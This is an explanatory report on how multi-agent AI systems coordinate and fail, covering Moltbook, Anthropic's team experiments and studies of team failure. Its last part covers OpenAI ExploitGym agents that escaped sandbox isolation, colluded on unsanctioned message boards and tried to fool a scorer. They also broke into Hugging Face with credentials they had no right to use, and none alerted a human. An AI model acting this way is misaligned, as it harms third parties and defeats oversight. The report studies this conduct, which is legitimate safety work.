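The most public example of agents talking among themselves was Moltbook, a Reddit-style message board meant only for AI agents, which opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. In screenshots that spread around the world, agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism or declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

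People were behind many of the alarming posts. Li cites three investigations. The security firm Wiz found that the site's database was unprotected and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let humans post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

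Li also looked for human prompting in the timing of posts. The agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, but its owner can prompt it at any time, which can make the intervals uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4 and 4 hours score 0, and intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours score more than 1. Li takes a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

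A high score suggests that a person was involved but doesn't prove it. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts at random with a fixed probability, its long-run score stays below 1, so a score above 1 needs another explanation. The cause could be a person, an outage, a change of settings or a busy day on the site.

Li traced six viral themes to their first posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is limited evidence because only four of the first posters had a usable timing score, and four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

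Li also used a 44-hour shutdown as a test, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. Hostility to humans fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. Li infers that people had been keeping the theme going, though the novelty may instead have worn off. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the restart, writing in one place that the human-prompted agents returned first and in another that the automated agents resumed before their owners did. The evidence of human authorship is therefore strong for particular screenshots but much less certain for the themes as a whole.

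The ordinary threads were duller. The largest coherent group in Li's analysis, about 9,000 of 227,000 posts, mixed philosophy with technical discussion. Other groups were cryptocurrency schemes or identical offers to trade upvotes. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts used the phrase "my human", which appeared in the site's own suggestions for what to write. Four apparently coordinated accounts produced nearly a third of all comments, almost all of them on a single day.

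Few of these Moltbook threads were back-and-forth conversations. About 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented back about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human social networks. A trait that grows by 10% with each message would grow little in such short exchanges, so Moltbook is a poor place to look for the drift seen in Claude Opus 4.

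### What a public forum can show

Even a post that an agent wrote unprompted that day may reflect its owner's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that announces a new religion may be following those instructions. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) notes that one person may control several agents and that some people may pose as agents, so a theme that seems to arise independently in ten accounts may come from one person.

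Outsiders also saw a skewed sample. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Much of what looks strange may be normal for any online forum. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) describes the lack of a comparison with a human forum as the largest gap in its evidence.

Researchers can still use Moltbook to study how a mixed population of people and agents behaves in public, how easily a few accounts can flood a site, and which posts attract attention, but not what agents do when nobody prompts them. To study that, they would need a closed forum where they know every agent's instructions, people cannot post, and the software records every message. They could give half the agents neutral instructions and the other half colourful personalities, and see which themes appear in both groups. The message board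 that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026 is a closer example of unprompted behaviour, because the agents started it themselves while working on other tasks.

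## Orchestrators, sub-agents and teams that fail at ordinary work

Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager asks a research agent whether the semiconductor shortage will delay 200 ventilators due in March. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Claude Research handles such requests. A lead agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and saves the plan to memory, because the system truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then writes an assignment for each sub-agent, and the sub-agents search the web at the same time and return their findings. The lead agent combines the findings, starts more sub-agents if something is missing, and passes the result to a citation agent, which matches the claims to their sources.

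Information can get lost at each of these steps. In early versions, the lead agent sometimes wrote assignments as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which in this example would leave out the ventilators and the deadline. After one such assignment, a sub-agent studied the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic says that the sub-agents misinterpreted the task, but the assignment didn't specify which period to cover or how to divide the work.

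More information is lost when the sub-agents report back. If five sub-agents each read 100,000 tokens and return 1,000, the lead agent sees 1% of what they read. This reduction is intended, but each sub-agent has to decide which 1% matters, perhaps without knowing about the ventilators, and it might leave out a line saying that a chip maker gives medical orders priority. The lead agent could not notice the omission, and the citation agent would not either, because it only finds sources for claims already in the report.

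In the 2025 system, the agents had few chances to repair such a loss. The lead agent waited for a whole set of sub-agents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked. The sub-agents also could not coordinate with each other.

### Fifty sub-agents for a simple question

Anthropic's early research agents also misjudged how much work a question needed. Some started 50 sub-agents for a simple query. Others searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, or carried on after they had found enough. Agents also distracted each other with too many updates.

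Anthropic dealt with this mainly by rewriting the prompts. It told the lead agent to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries. It also set rules for effort: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents only for complex research. Under these rules, a comparison takes at most about 60 calls, whereas 50 sub-agents making only three calls each would take 150.

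Duplicated searches and distracting updates are better examples of group failure than starting 50 sub-agents, which is one agent's mistake even though it affects many others. A single agent can repeat a search, but it has the earlier search in its context and no other agents to interrupt it. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the sub-agents behaved, so a developer cannot test the parts separately and assume they will work together.

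Anthropic does not say how often any of this happened, so its account shows what can go wrong but not which problems matter most.

### Counting the ways that teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, tried to count such failures. They collected more than 200 records of seven open-source systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as designer, programmer and tester. In another, AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. Six of the systems failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. They were tested on different benchmarks, so their failure rates are not directly comparable.

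Annotators read more than 150 runs from five of the systems, without a preset list of failures to look for, and described each problem they saw. They grouped the descriptions into kinds of failure, continuing until new runs added no new kinds, and ended up with 14. Three annotators then labelled the same runs separately to see whether they agreed.

The annotators measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. On the first five runs, they scored only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions and tried again on two fresh sets of five runs, scoring 0.92 and 0.84. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of those two scores. On two systems that weren't used to write the definitions, they scored 0.79. That is good agreement, but the annotators had spent hours settling their differences, and outsiders who only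 read the definitions might agree less.

OpenAI's model o1 labelled the remaining runs. It matched the human labels 94% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 74% agreement because most kinds of failure are absent from most runs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. The model missed 23% of the failures that people had found, and about 17% of those it reported were wrong. The researchers have since published a larger dataset, *MAD*, with 1,642 labelled runs. Its file of human labels covers 19 runs, so the larger counts rely heavily on a model's judgment.

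| Group of failures | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification and system design | 42% | ChatDev had to write a word game with a new word each day. It used a fixed list of words, even after a second request ruled that out. |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | A phone agent had instructions showing that the username was a phone number. It did not tell its supervisor, which had supplied an email address, and the login kept failing. |
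| Verification | 21% | ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves, because they checked little more than whether the code compiled and had comments. |

These shares come from the April 2025 version of the paper. A second diagram in that version shows 37%, 31% and 31%, apparently from an earlier count, so the exact shares are not very reliable.

The name of the middle group is also misleading. The most common failure in it, at 14% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 2%. The most common failure overall, at 17%, is repeating a step. Cemri and colleagues therefore counted many failures that occur in teams but are not group failures as defined here, and they did not give single agents the same tasks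 for comparison.

Some of the categories also depend on how the systems were built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that repeated steps, lost conversation history and unexpected conversation restarts occur only when agents share a process, and not when each agent has its own context. Those three make up 23% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. The argument seems too strong for repeated steps, since any agent with a long context can lose track of what it has done. But it is a good reason not to apply Cemri and colleagues' percentages to agents that belong to different companies.

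Cemri and colleagues think that better models will not be enough, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. They changed ChatDev's design while keeping its model and tasks the same. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an added check of whether the program met the user's overall aim raised it by 15.6. These gains support the view that design causes some of the failures, but ChatDev still failed on more than half of its tasks. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the experiment cannot show how well a newer model would have done with the original design.

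### The same budget for one agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single agents with teams that had the same prompts, tools and total budget. It used six benchmarks and tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on most of them, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents.

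The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work apart and the software joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs sub-agents and checks their work. In a decentralised team, peers debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the sub-agents write to each other.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
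| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | about 21% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 62% | about 56% |
| Fixing real software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. But in finance, teams with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than the single agent, while in Minecraft, teams of independent agents scored 70% lower. Peers did best on web searches and office tasks, but beat the single agent by only about three to four percentage points.

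The benefit depended mostly on whether the task could be split. In the finance tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and told another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

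Because the token budget was fixed, such waste left less room to think. Each attempt used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning on average. A single agent spread these over about 7 turns, or roughly 670 tokens a turn. A hybrid team used so much of its budget on coordination that it took about 44 turns and had only about 110 tokens for each.

These results are compatible with the success of Claude Research, which had no such limit on tokens. In Anthropic's analysis of a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues studied teams that used no more tokens than a single agent, so a team had to make up for the tokens its members used on messages to each other.

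They also offer a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse if a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. However, single agents succeeded at 63% of the office tasks, and teams of peer agents still did slightly better. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakens once the analysis accounts for all 260 results coming from only six benchmarks.

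The researchers' full model was more useful for choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for guessing. It could not reliably predict how often agents would succeed on an unfamiliar kind of task. The AI models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and two benchmarks had only 20 tasks per combination, so any single result from those benchmarks has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

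### How errors grow

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The ratio of failed tasks is much smaller, about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed on 63% of all tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of 1.18.

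The larger figure is hard to interpret. The same paper reports no coordination failures in independent teams, since their agents never communicate. The measure also did not predict success once the researchers controlled for other differences between the teams. The ratio of failed tasks is more reliable.

Independent teams also do poorly partly because their answers are joined together without choosing between them. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote would be right about 65% of the time. Working separately can therefore be useful if something compares the answers afterwards.

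Voting does not help when each step builds on the last. If a task has five such steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.95⁵, or 77%. At ten steps it is 60%. This assumes that one mistake ruins the result, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice a failed test and go back.

If a checker after each step catches and corrects 80% of the errors, the worker's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of finishing all five steps correctly rises from 77% to 95%. But if the checker has exactly the same blind spots as the worker, it approves every error and the chance stays at 77%. If it shares half of the worker's blind spots and catches 80% of the remaining errors, it catches 40% overall, and the chance rises to 86%.

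So a checker's value depends on whether its errors differ from the worker's, and a second copy of the same model may not differ much. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams with an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. If that reduction applied to every step in the example, success would rise only from 77% to about 82%. The reduction was larger in finance, at 31.4%, probably because numbers are easier to check than open-ended claims.

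Mixing different models didn't help much here, though it is an obvious way to get different errors. On web searches, centralised teams of mixed models did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed groups of peers did 2 points better. Each mixed team swapped some strong agents for weaker ones, so these results don't show that diversity is useless. To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers would have to mix models that are equally good at the task but make different mistakes.

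A checker also has to look at the right thing. *MetaGPT* and *ChatDev* both had dedicated review agents, and Cemri and colleagues found fewer failures in them overall than in systems without reviewers, despite the approved chess program. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared, and more checking of that kind would have made the result worse. Both are single cases, so they don't show how often checking fails in these ways.

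### How large a team can usefully grow

Adding agents increases the amount of talk faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns *T* to the number of agents *n* and obtained

*T* = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

By this formula, a team of three takes about 24 turns and a team of six takes about 69, so doubling the team nearly triples the turns. The researchers conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once the team exceeds three or four.

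Other measurements put the limit higher. When Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine agents, an older and weaker Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best size for groups of peers was smaller. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in teams building applications, token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Lower token use does not show that eight agents produced the best software. The best size evidently depends on the model, the task and what the developer wants to save, and none of these figures is a general limit.

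### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's study of August 2026 used much larger groups. Two of its experiments on Claude agents concern teams at ordinary work. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws so that they could be fixed. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all received the same prompt. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

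A group of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents running the same model independently found 21. But the group also used more tokens, 27 million compared with 6.5 million. Anthropic had also told the independent agents to search only certain core parts of each project, while the group could look anywhere. About half of the group's flaws were outside those core parts.

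Because the group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, we can adjust for both differences. In 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64 flaws, about 32 of them in the core parts. That is about one and a half times the other method's 21, down from nearly thirteen times before the adjustments. Anthropic describes the two methods as roughly comparable in tokens per flaw when it counts only the core parts.

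Even the adjusted figures do not isolate the benefit of communication, because the group's agents could also choose where to look, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. A fairer test would give 45 agents the same freedom and budget but no forum. The choice of model also made a large difference, since a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

Anthropic calls the methods complementary because they found only 12 of the same flaws. The group missed nine of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, despite its far larger budget. A developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible has some reason to use both methods. The task also suits large groups of agents unusually well, because an agent that overlooks a flaw does not spoil the others' work.

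### Building a game together

Anthropic's other team experiment required agents to depend on each other. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Again, each agent had its own machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To add something, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change that becomes part of the shared program once someone merges it.

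The games were all bad. They did not run at human speed, and players would have struggled to understand the controls. But the way the groups failed to work together depended on the model.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that reached the shared program fell steeply as groups grew from 10 agents to 80. The 80 Sonnet agents opened 876 pull requests and the 80 Opus agents opened 980, but both groups closed few of them. Agents edited the same files, their changes conflicted, and they abandoned the work. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of each other's files.

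Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. The score averages the fraction of each file that other agents wrote, across all the files an agent worked on, with more weight on files where the agent wrote a larger share. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. A score near 0 means the agent works almost alone, and a score near 1 means it mostly makes small contributions to other agents' files.

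Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of merging with a relatively high score for sharing. Anthropic treats this as the better form of coordination, but a low sharing score is not necessarily a fault. Human programmers often divide a project so that each person looks after certain files, to avoid merge conflicts. This becomes a problem when nobody takes responsibility for making the parts fit together. Neither measure detects that problem, since a team can merge every change and still produce an unplayable game.

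The poor games are not clear evidence of a group failure either, because a single agent might well have made something just as bad. Anthropic thinks the models have poor taste in games and need a good deal of human direction, and the study reports no result for an agent working alone. The share of work that was merged is stronger evidence, because it fell as the group grew while the model and the task stayed the same.

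Anthropic also varied how the groups were organised. Some agents were free to form their own teams, some were told which teams to form, and others took assignments from an agent designated as chief executive. The structure made little difference, which counts against Anthropic's own suggestion that models struggle mainly with peers and unclear hierarchies. If the lack of a boss had been the main problem, appointing one should have helped more. Kim and colleagues also found similar average success rates, 48% for peers and 46% for teams under an orchestrator. An orchestrator seems to help when it has a sensible way to divide the work, which it doesn't get just by being appointed.

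### Ethics and obedience in groups

A team of agents may be unsafe as well as inefficient, even if each agent is safe on its own. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of agents acted less ethically than a single model.

One possible reason is that information is lost during delegation. Suppose a lender wants to sell more of an expensive loan. An orchestrator tells one sub-agent to find customers who rarely read their contracts, another to write a short, friendly offer, and a third to send the offer to a list. A single agent doing all three jobs would have the whole plan in its context and might object. The agent that writes the offer has seen nothing objectionable, and the one that sends it has only a list of names. Each acts acceptably given the information it has, but the organisation still targets people who are easy to mislead.

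This explanation could be tested by letting every sub-agent read the full request. If missing context is the cause, the organisation should then behave better. If it doesn't, the cause may be something else, such as sub-agents deferring to their orchestrator or assuming that someone else has already considered the ethics. In any comparison with a single agent, that agent would need the same budget and opportunities to do harm, since an organisation that gets more done also has more chances to do something wrong.

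Correction raises a similar difficulty. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond describe agents that accept correction individually but not as a group. An experiment testing for this has to account for group size. If each of five agents independently obeys an order to stop 95% of the time, all five will stop in only about 77% of trials, so only a rate well below that would suggest that the agents were making each other less obedient.

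A correction can also fail without any agent disobeying. Suppose a user tells one member of a team to stop rewriting the payment system. That agent stops and returns the task to the team's shared list, and another agent that never received the order picks it up. Testing each agent alone would miss this failure, because each one obeys the orders it receives. To prevent it, the software would have to cancel the task or send the order to every agent that could take it on.

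## OpenAI's agents and the unsanctioned message board, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that each give an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit that flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

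About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and the records of their runs.

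About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, without the usual filters against dangerous cyber activity. METR does not report how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so the split does not show which model was more likely to join.

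### From a request for a file to a break-in

The agents made contact through a shared package server, which they used to install software. The server did not isolate its users from one another, so an agent could see what others were fetching and leave text where they would find it. The dates below combine OpenAI's account with METR's.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent that lacks a file for its task leaves a note on the server asking others to upload it. |
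| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym agents that are using the server as a message board, but advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents brings the server down. OpenAI discovers that agents had gained control of it, replaces it, and resumes its tests. |
| 8 July | Agents start new message boards on the replacement server. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed, and posts them on the main board. |
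| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds switch to the attack. |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at the same moment. METR could not establish why. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. |

Replacing the server erased the old messages, but new agents built another board within about two days. They did so more than once. The agent that founded the main board did not know others had started a different one about five hours earlier.

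### How an agent came to join

The agent that founded the main board had spent hours on its task before concluding that the flaw it had been given could not produce the flag. It had noticed other agents on the server, and in its first message it asked them for ideas.

Many of the agents that followed had the same difficulty. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

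ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, yet only 22% have never been solved. OpenAI's scoring did not check how agents got the correct flag, so both figures could be right if some agents used another route.

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they could work. OpenAI let some of them reason for much longer than its commercial products allow, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. An agent with an impossible task and little time fails and stops, but given more time it runs out of legitimate ideas and starts to examine its surroundings. The package server was one of the few things these agents could reach.

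Agents that came across the board were often excited. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A newcomer had good reason to stay, since another agent might have the same task. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams.

The agents on the board took less than four hours to find a way to work out the correct flag for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrongly believed that OpenAI was running an automated scorer that would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by cheating.

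Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to make a cheat look legitimate to a scorer that did not exist. They tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, interfere with the scoring, and falsify the records of their own actions. Agents with different tasks shared an interest in this, because a way to fool the scorer would help all of them.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. METR had AI agents sort the reasons given in the chains of thought of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

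| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

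OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. METR's agents judged that to be the main motive for only about 30 of the 100, and judged interest in the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and an agent looking through earlier attempts could have been interested in either the solutions or the scorer. In both accounts, the agents attacked a real company to get a better score on a test.

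### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent with the founder's task and a much larger budget arrived. The founder sent it a file of notes and left it to take over the research. The new agent thought there were "too many duplicate efforts", so it divided the work into projects and handed them out.

This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it accounted for about 20% of assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were leading the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

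The developers' rules on whose instructions count did not require any of these agents to obey it. One researcher at OpenAI suggested to METR that agents might have followed such requests because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not investigate this.

Deference probably explains only part of the coordinator's influence. Three-quarters of the agents in METR's sample joined the attack without mentioning an assignment. Others looked for work unprompted. One found the board and reasoned that it should perhaps join an existing team. The coordinator also had advantages over its peers because it had the founder's notes, a plan, and enough budget to outlast most of them. In Anthropic's experiment with teams building games, by contrast, appointing a chief executive made little difference.

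### Agents that gave up their own tasks

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never watch its work being scored. A group can get around this if one agent submits and arranges for the others to learn what happens next. The agent that submits gains nothing and may spoil its own result.

METR found many experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In one of the more drastic ones, an agent asked another to test a method that might permanently crash its system. The second agent agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings on the board not to repeat it.

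The coordinator assigned some long-running agents to recruit volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One recruit first promised to take part, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to delay the test for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the recruit had already seen its flag and could no longer score, while the test result would save hundreds of other agents. The recruit noted an instinct not to waste its remaining budget, but decided to go ahead. METR could not confirm that it went through with the test.

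Agents often argued that they had nothing to lose. They called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen their flag illegitimately, because they expected the imagined scorer to disqualify them. Suppose such an agent gives itself a 5% chance of passing and thinks an experiment would raise the chances of 200 peers by one percentage point each. By running the experiment, it gives up 0.05 expected passes, and its peers gain two. The sacrifice is small, but it makes sense only if the agent cares about its peers' scores.

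The agent that first proposed learning about the scorer in this way set up its own test, but removed it minutes before submitting because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. METR also looked for free-riders, agents that took the group's discoveries while pushing the general work onto others, and did not notice any. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, but they usually shared what they found.

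### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents were using the same files, so they needed rules. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait or VETO to block a proposal, and each shared file or job had an owner.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to change it. The file disappeared and the owner did not answer. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked at how a teammate had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner came back, it thanked the member that had restored the file and took over again.

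At other times the rules had no practical effect. One agent posted a risky proposal on the board, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and proceeded when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten shared files despite its hold, and suspected a reckless or malicious colleague. Most such disputes were between agents that wanted the same outcome, and agents with opposed tasks have less reason to respect each other's holds.

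On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody had intended. Soon afterwards agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages. A signature showed that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

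The board is some evidence against Anthropic's view that models struggle among peers, since the agents on it developed mailboxes, ownership and signatures in less than five days. According to METR, the group achieved several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way past the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of the joint work helped and how much was a distraction.

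### "Peers doing it"

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it." METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to.

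In the clearest case of restraint, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It worried that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email for the same reason, and the first agent obeyed.

This bears on the idea that models behave worse when no human appears to have a stake. Agents that were willing to break into a company's servers stopped short of deceiving one of its users, perhaps because the email involved a particular person. This is only one case, and the agents may have learned a more specific rule against social engineering than against misusing servers. They were also willing to break in even though they knew Hugging Face was a real company, so if a human stake restrains models,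 it evidently has to be more vivid than that.

No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one. One agent that found an exposed private key called for urgent action on the message board, as though the board were the proper authority.

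These agents knew that the messages came from other agents and still gave them weight. Their chains of thought refer constantly to peers, the team and the board, so misjudging the source of a message cannot explain much of their conduct.

### What the group added

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. About 20% were taking part when an agent first showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and the share rose steeply over the rest of the day.

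Most of the agents were copies of one model, with similar tasks and the same news, so they might have made the same choice without influencing each other. To test whether the behaviour spread from one agent to the next, researchers could give the same opportunity to copies that have no contact, copies that read that their peers have joined, and copies that read that their peers have refused. If the second group attacked most often and the third least, peers' conduct would be part of the cause. The remark about "peers doing it" suggests that it was, although the agent may have been making an excuse for something it would have done anyway.

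Single agents were already willing to break rules without a large group around them. OpenAI reports that on 8 May, days before the first note on the server, an agent in training tried to misuse the package server to reach the internet because its task needed files it could not open. On 13 May, another agent used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a missing file.

Being in a group did make the inclination far more dangerous, because the agents shared what they found. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding working credentials. If 1,200 agents search separately, at least one will almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%), but on average only about six will. If they share a board, one success gives all 1,200 the credentials. In the actual incident, one agent found the credentials and later discovered how to extract files. Another repeated the method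 and posted it, and hundreds then used it. The break-in at this scale was a group failure, though some agents would probably have misbehaved alone.

### Training to work with other agents

OpenAI believes the research model generalised from its training in delegation, in which agents write to each other through an official collaboration tool. The model had learned that working with other agents is useful, so it looked for ways to do so even when OpenAI had not provided the tool and the other agents had unrelated tasks.

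OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from training to look for the origin of the habit. In rare cases, agents had used improvised channels while the collaboration tool was off. They often began by leaving notes on shared systems as a memory aid, or to test whether they could. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and started to reply. OpenAI gives an invented example in which one agent offers the answer to question 12 of a test and asks for the answer to question 19. Training then rewarded the practice when it led to better results.

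In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data an agent was not supposed to share, rose sharply. Training with the tool seems more likely to have taught agents to make more use of contacts they would have made anyway than to increasingly seek each other out, which one might expect to raise the overall rate too. The habit of contacting each other may also have formed before this run.

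The research model was in training while the first message board existed on the package server, so it may have learned directly from experience that this kind of server was a good place to find other agents, without generalising from the official tool.

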